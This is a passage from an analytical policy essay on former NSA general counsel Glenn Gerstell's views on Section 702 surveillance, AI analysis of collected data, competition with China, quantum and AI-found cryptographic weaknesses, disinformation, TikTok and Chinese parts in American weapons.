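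His third argument is that agents run queries early, to find out whether there is a threat at all, when they could rarely show probable cause. If foreign criminals attack a hospital with ransomware, the FBI may need to check within hours whether they plan to attack other hospitals in the same chain, but a warrant would take days. In 2026, Gerstell added the example of a dead or captured terrorist whose phone lists a contact called "Joe" with an American number. That entry would not justify a warrant, and an exception for emergencies wouldn't help because nothing about Joe looks urgent.

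In 2023, a divided Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), the independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs for their effect on rights, proposed a compromise. The FBI could run the query freely but would need a court order to read the results, and to get one it would have to show that the material was likely to contain foreign intelligence. Gerstell called this "mostly privacy theater" because a judge would hardly ever disbelieve the FBI's sworn statement. He preferred stricter approvals, more audits, better training and fewer people with permission to search. Congress adopted many of these measures in April 2024.

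### The civil-liberties answer

The objection of principle is that agencies must certify each year that they are not using Section 702 to target Americans, and then, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out, they routinely search the results for Americans. To collect those Americans' messages directly, they would have needed a warrant or a similar court order. Gerstell replies that an agent may lawfully read a message collected under Section 702 the day it arrives, so storing it should make no difference. But searching for a particular American differs from reading a foreign target's messages.

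In December 2024 a federal judge, LaShann DeArcy Hall, accepted a version of this objection, ruling in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that US-person queries need a warrant or a recognized exception. According to Just Security's *Court Says Warrant Needed for U.S. Person Queries*, no court had ruled this way before. Gerstell's statement about the courts was out of date within a year. In 2026 he acknowledged the ruling, called it the only one of its kind and said a higher court might well overturn it. The case is on appeal.

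Critics also point to the FBI's record. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, lists searches for 141 Black Lives Matter protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Its researcher Elizabeth Goitein (2026) told the Senate that the law required a warrant in a small class of criminal cases from 2018 to 2024, and that the FBI never complied. This record weakens Gerstell's "theater" argument. A judge might approve nearly every application, but an agent who had to swear to a reason for each name would probably not have searched for 19,000 donors.

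The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) answers the hospital example by pointing out that the warrant rule reformers proposed would exempt searches for the technical signatures of an attack and searches of metadata (who contacted whom, and when). A victim could also consent to a search, as a hospital under attack presumably would at once. Joe's case is harder because the FBI wants the content of his messages, and he can't consent without learning of the investigation. The warrant rule would hamper the FBI in cases like his, though nobody outside the government can say how common they are.

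Gerstell relies heavily on how far the number of FBI queries has fallen:

| Year | FBI queries about Americans | Queries that returned anything |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 119,000 | not given |
| 2023 | about 57,000 | not given |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 38%, or about 2,100 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 28%, or about 2,100 |

The 94% fall since 2022 is good evidence that the 2024 reforms changed the FBI's behavior. It also weakens his argument that warrants would be impractical, because in 2024 he expected the FBI to run "at least tens of thousands" of queries a year even under tighter rules. If the FBI needed a warrant only to read what it found, it would file at most about 2,100 applications a year at 2025 levels, or eight per working day. That might still be too many for a small court, as he maintains, and other agencies run queries too, but it is far fewer than he predicted.

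He also wrote in April 2026 that there had been "no serious indication of abuse" since the reforms. That month, Senator Ron Wyden said that "sensitive" searches, which involve journalists and political or religious organizations, had more than tripled in a year and that the FBI refused to explain why, according to Reason's *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (2026). The increase doesn't prove abuse, but outsiders can't rule it out without an explanation.

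### Where the law stood in late 2026

Congress failed to pass longer extensions of Section 702 and agreed only on two short ones before it lapsed in June 2026. Collection has continued under a new certification that the surveillance court approved in March and that remains valid until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Companies must still hand over data until then.

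In November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress arrived, while Wyden and others held out for a warrant requirement. One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that this was still unsettled on 18 November and that more than 25 civil society groups opposed it.

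### AI that searches the collected data

Gerstell has not applied his legal argument to AI, but one can infer from it that if searching lawfully collected messages is not surveillance, then having a language model summarize them is not surveillance either.

His safeguards are harder to transfer to AI. Under the 2024 reforms, an agent must justify each query in writing, a supervisor or lawyer must approve it, and auditors check it afterward. These steps depend on each query being a separate event with a person's name attached. If an analyst asked a model to list everyone in the database who seems to be helping a foreign company evade sanctions, the request would name no American, but the answer might name dozens, and the model might have processed thousands of Americans' messages to produce it. The model would also skip the stage where an agent sees only the number and type of contacts, which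 is central to Gerstell's claim that queries barely affect privacy. Someone who accepts his reasoning should therefore want the same records and approvals for a model's searches as for a person's.

*Why bother querying FISA databases when you can prompt instead*, by the advocacy group Restore the Fourth, raises a related concern that an agent could avoid having to log or justify a search by prompting a chatbot instead of running a query. It does not show that any agency has done this. The proposed Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026 would address part of the problem. According to a summary from Senator Lee's office, the bill defines a query as the use of any terms to retrieve Section 702 information, "whether manually or by automated means", and requires court approval to read Americans' messages. It covers searches that use a term tied to an American or that seek information about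 one. The sanctions request might fall outside the bill if the analyst was not looking for Americans.

### The safeguards he accepts

Gerstell's fullest list of safeguards comes from an April 2020 CSIS commentary on tracking the coronavirus, *Public Surveillance to Keep Us Healthy and Protect Our Privacy*. He expected the government to need AI to analyze the data, and he took his principles from national security surveillance. He wanted the government to collect only the data it needed, limit who could search it and for what purposes, and delete it afterward. He also wanted public reporting, independent oversight, a clear statute, and solid evidence that the surveillance and the analysis were effective, fair and non-discriminatory.

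He also thought that whoever collected the data should almost certainly not analyze and keep it. This was stricter than his proposal seven months earlier, when he wanted companies to do all three. He wrote that the NSA and CIA should have no role in the health program beyond giving some technical advice.

In May 2025 he joined two other former government lawyers for a CSIS discussion, *Rule of Law* (2025). The announcement describes the rule of law as a "cornerstone of national security" and raises the question of how to protect it from external and internal attacks, but doesn't include Gerstell's answer.

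FBI supervisors and Justice Department lawyers, who answer to the president, do most of the Section 702 approvals and audits that Gerstell defends. The surveillance court reviews the general procedures, but no judge sees an individual query. Gerstell acknowledged in 2026 that some Democrats hesitated to give such a powerful tool to an administration they did not trust. Internal checks do little to address that concern, while a warrant requirement would leave the decision to a judge outside the executive branch.

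### The oversight board and the rules for AI

In May 2024, PCLOB (2024) asked the public what it should examine about AI in counterterrorism. Several of its questions overlap with Gerstell's 2020 list, including those on bias, privacy and how to measure whether the tools work. The board also went beyond anything he has written by asking what standards an AI tool must meet before agencies use it in operations, what recourse people have if it malfunctions, and whether analysts can "ever be sure" that AI-assisted analysis is correct. Gerstell's safeguards mostly control who sees the data and why. They would not help someone wrongly suspected because of a model's mistake if the analyst was authorized and followed every rule.

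Early in 2025 the Trump administration removed two Democrats from the board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and the chair's planned departure left one Republican as its only member. The Record reported that the board could no longer open or close projects, though its staff could continue existing work. A district court ruled for the two men in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) suspended that order on 1 July. The appeals court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether the president could fire members of another independent agency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The Supreme Court had ruled on that question by mid-2026, and commentary on the decision suggests that the president won.

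The remaining member, Beth Williams, explained in 2025 that a policy adopted the previous October lets staff reports come out as long as one member is left. In April 2026, Gerstell quoted one of these reports as evidence that US-person queries had helped to stop threats to human life. The report deserves some weight, but staff wrote it, and a majority of the board favored court approval when it last had its full membership.

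Rules written specifically for intelligence agencies' use of AI are looser still. Reason's *The Intelligence Community's AI Revolution* describes the ethics framework from Trump's first term as a "living guide" more than a rigid checklist. The Biden administration added chief AI officers and more risk management. In a 2025 memo, the White House budget office told agencies to speed up AI adoption. The memo may exempt the intelligence agencies from safeguards that apply elsewhere in government.

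Gerstell's preferred forum is the FISA Reform Commission, of which he is a member. In April 2026 he was still asking Congress to finish appointing the commission's members and to fund it.

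## What does he think competition with China requires?

In the 2019 essay, Gerstell says he wants American intelligence agencies to learn much more about technology and finance, and government and companies to work together more closely. His later work on China deals with narrower problems, such as disinformation, TikTok and Chinese parts in American weapons, and rarely mentions AI. It is also more cautious in places. He has argued, for example, that banning TikTok could make the United States less safe.

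### China as an economic rival

In the essay, Gerstell describes China as the first adversary since the United States became a global power to pose an "existential" economic threat as well as a political and military one. He thinks the contest is uneven because China directs government and business together toward its strategic goals, while Americans treat such goals as the federal government's job and leave companies "largely free" to pursue profit.

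He also considers it "almost inescapable" that China's economy will become larger than that of the United States. It was already larger in 2019 by purchasing power, but it was still well behind in 2025 at market exchange rates. His argument doesn't really depend on total size, because a smaller economy can lead in particular technologies.

Gerstell draws two main conclusions. The first is that intelligence agencies, which spent decades learning about Chinese and Russian weapons and military doctrine, now need comparable knowledge of AI, quantum computing, synthetic biology and global finance. He expects this knowledge to take many years to build. To judge whether China can mass-produce an advanced chip (the example is not his), an agency needs people who understand chip factories and people who can trace subsidies. Most of them work in companies and universities.

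Second, he thinks government and business must cooperate in "unprecedented" ways, which will require new attitudes on both sides and changes in law. Gerstell does not draft legislation, but he raises several options without advocating them, including joint work on strategic goals such as quantum computing, a duty to report cyberattacks, and a requirement that companies share proprietary data and technology directly relevant to national security. Compulsory sharing would be far more intrusive than the other two, and he does not say who would decide what is relevant.

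### Does China's data give it an edge in AI?

Gerstell rejects China's central store of personal data, which he says ranges from iris scans to DNA, as "antithetical to our values". Others worried that the United States would lose its lead in AI because of such scruples. In C4ISRNET's *Without a clearer ethics policy, the US could lose the military tech* (2019), Josh Marcuse of the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group, predicted that China would lead "an authoritarian way of doing AI for national security". The article pointed out that China can gather and combine data faster because privacy rules barely restrict it.

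Gerstell does not make this argument, and it fits badly with his expectation that companies will hold far more data than any government. The argument's strength also depends on the kind of data. Images of millions of Chinese faces help China build systems that track people in China, including foreign spies, but they are of little use for studying a Russian submarine. Language models learn largely from text that developers in both countries can collect. The worry is therefore most convincing for surveillance tools such as facial recognition.

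### The quantum computing scenario

Much online encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful amount of time, such as finding the two large prime numbers that someone multiplied to make an enormous one. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve them quickly. Gerstell thought it more likely than not that China or the United States would build such a machine before the middle of the century, though he allowed that perhaps nobody ever would. He imagines the following:

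1. One country builds the machine and keeps it secret, perhaps for several years.
2. Its rivals keep using the old encryption, so it can read their current communications, including financial transactions and messages between weapons systems.
3. It also reads old messages that it intercepted and stored in the hope of decrypting them one day.
4. It has to work out how to use what it learns without revealing that it has the machine.

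During the Second World War, Britain faced the last of these problems after it broke Germany's Enigma cipher. Before attacking a ship it had located by codebreaking, it often sent a reconnaissance plane so that the Germans would think the plane had found the ship.

Gerstell believes the winner of this competition could make the loser's military power "almost irrelevant". He rejects a comparison with the years after 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, because the power to decrypt everything would not have the "very real limits" of a nuclear monopoly.

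This is unconvincing because the need for secrecy is a severe limit. A country that used forged messages to shut down its rival's banks would expose its capability, and the rival would start replacing its encryption. American nuclear weapons could deter people because everyone knew about them. A quantum computer would also do much less damage to systems in which both sides already share a secret key.

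Gerstell was too pessimistic in calling the move to quantum-resistant encryption "theoretical and thus uncertain". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was already assessing candidate methods in 2019 and has since issued standards. In July 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that "we're in the midst of a historic transition" to the new methods (quoted in Willison 2026). Gerstell also expected the move to take decades, and it still may. His concern about messages that an adversary has already stored still stands, because new encryption can't protect them.

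### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

The most serious recent warning about encryption came from AI companies. On 2 December 2026, three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The three bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). But in a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that the conflicting warnings rattled markets.

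Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They have not named the algorithms and will not publish their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the flaws would be to exploit.

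These events differ from Gerstell's scenario. He had listed cryptography among the fields in which the government still led, but private companies made these discoveries. The NSA may already have known about the weaknesses, though it probably wouldn't say so. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that no country could count on keeping such knowledge to itself for years. The companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also reported what they found instead of hiding it, and now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years early.

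Part of the scenario still applies. Until other organizations replace their encryption, a small group of people at two companies and in the US government knows where the flaws are. The NSA could in principle use that knowledge to spy on foreign systems, but there is no public evidence that it has.

Post-quantum encryption may have weaknesses of its own. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any system in production.

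### Disinformation and hacking contractors

AI has a clearer role in *Statement of Glenn S. Gerstell* (Gerstell, 2021), his April 2021 testimony on information warfare to a House subcommittee. He warned that adversaries would use AI to produce "probably undetectable" fake video and audio. He imagined Russia releasing a fake sex video of a congressional candidate days before an election. People might then stop trusting genuine news as well. He also expected AI to shape which news people see.

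He proposed making some deliberate falsehoods illegal, such as wrong information about polling places, and amending Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. He also wanted a national disinformation center within the intelligence community, modeled on the one for counterterrorism. He thought teaching digital literacy and civics in schools might matter most. He hoped AI would help platforms identify doctored videos, though he also predicted that the best fakes would be undetectable.

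In March 2024 Gerstell wrote an article for Barron's, which CSIS lists as *Private Sector Hacking Is on the Rise. A Leak Shows How China Operates*. The leak was presumably of files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that, according to Defense One, hacked targets in Europe, Asia and North America for China's police and state security departments. The files show the kind of partnership between state and business that he wrote about in 2019, but not a very efficient one. *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (Krebs on Security, 2024) quotes chats in which an employee reports hacking a university on the client's list, only to learn that the client had not asked for it.

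That October, Gerstell moderated a CSIS discussion with Michael Casey, then the government's senior counterintelligence official. CSIS's announcement, *Counterintelligence 2.0*, lists threats from China and how companies can protect themselves as topics, but does not mention AI. Gerstell's role was to ask questions, not make proposals.

### TikTok

Gerstell has discussed TikTok, the video app that belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance, more than any other Chinese technology. In *A TikTok ban won't solve our problems*, a reprinted New York Times article, Gerstell (2023) most wanted a privacy law covering all apps, then a sale to an American company, then an arrangement in which American executives controlled content and user data. He would accept a ban only if these failed.

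He pointed out that China could still buy Americans' data from brokers, and thought other countries would see a ban as little different from China's own censorship. A ban would also push the two economies apart. He argued that China has more reason to avoid a confrontation while its companies do business in America, and that each new restriction "potentially both emboldens and further isolates China".

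In 2024 Congress required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. In The Cipher Brief's *Coming soon, a Supreme Court ruling on TikTok, China and national security* (January 2025), Gerstell said that the risk was real but that nobody had shown that China had manipulated the app. He suggested a "seal of approval" for products free of Chinese surveillance. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral interviewed alongside him, said that "Free Tibet" material was 40 times more likely to be available on Instagram than on TikTok. This does not prove that Beijing was responsible, because the two apps have different users, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

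Gerstell agreed that covert influence was the greater danger, but objected that China could also spread propaganda on an American-owned app. Montgomery's argument is stronger here, because an app's owner decides what everyone sees and doesn't have to compete for attention as a propagandist on Facebook does.

By July 2025, President Trump was declining to enforce the TikTok ban. Gerstell told PBS's *Congress Banned TikTok. So Why Is It Still on Your Phone?* (2025) that the ban had been a bad idea, but that ignoring it might make Americans doubt the next national security warning. He considered the risk of theft of strategically valuable data "pretty low". He wanted Americans to check the app for disinformation and to keep user data in the United States.

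In the same interview he mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese AI system, along with routers, home cameras and port cranes, as products Americans had adopted before thinking about the risks. He said the government needed a "coherent, principled" approach instead of reacting to one product at a time. This is the closest he has come to a policy on Chinese AI, but it does not distinguish the risk of sending data to China from the risks in the model itself. If an American company runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers, users' questions need not go to China, but the model may still give slanted answers or contain hidden flaws.

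### Chinese parts in American weapons

Gerstell's most detailed plan for cooperation between government and business concerns the defense supply chain. He and Andrea McFeely of MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, present it in *How to keep China out of the Pentagon's weapons* (Defense One, 2024). They begin with the discovery of a Chinese alloy in some F-35 jet engines, which grounded 18 new fighters in Texas until the Air Force decided the parts were safe.

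They want defense contractors to report suspicious parts and suppliers to the Pentagon. Its analysts would check the reports against classified information and warn other contractors, much as the government already shares warnings about cyberattacks. Congress would have to:

- give companies that report in good faith a "safe harbor" from lawsuits, even if they turn out to be wrong;
- exempt these reports from antitrust law;
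- give the Pentagon express authority to share damaging information about suppliers.

They suggest using "automation" to find hidden ownership and other risks, but do not mention AI. The plan is much more practical than the 2019 essay because it shows which laws stand in the way and draws on the disappointing response to an earlier information-sharing law. Its weak point is that suppliers might get notice and a chance to protest only in "some appropriate cases", so others could lose business because of a mistake they never hear about.

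### Safeguards and shared risks

In his 2019 essay, Gerstell warns that failure in critical technologies could reduce the United States to "a clearly subordinate role", but he says very little about which safeguards should accompany the effort to win. This leaves the essay open to the objection that a country may treat every safeguard as a handicap if it believes that losing a technological contest would be disastrous.

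His writing on TikTok offers a partial answer. He warned in 2023 that "political winds" could push Congress into bold action without thought for the long term, and later complained that it had adopted the ban without a single hearing on alternatives. He also argued that America wins when it shows the world it is open and democratic. But he was discussing speech and trade, and he has not said which limits on AI he would keep if China were close to overtaking the United States.

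Treating relations with China as a contest can also hide dangers that both countries face, such as military AI that malfunctions or criminals who use AI for cyberattacks. Gerstell touched on such dangers in 2019, when he wrote that cyberdefense agencies might have to work with those of "adversary or competitor nations". He also asked whether leaders would go to war more readily if they could sacrifice machines instead of people, but he proposed no agreement to prevent this. The 2026 cryptography findings are an example of a shared risk, because a flaw in widely used mathematics exposes everyone who relies on it.

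By late 2026 the two governments were both competing and talking. American export curbs on advanced technology began in Trump's first term, continued under President Biden and had intensified by October 2025, according to a commentary in China-US Focus. In September 2026, Axios reported that Washington had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.
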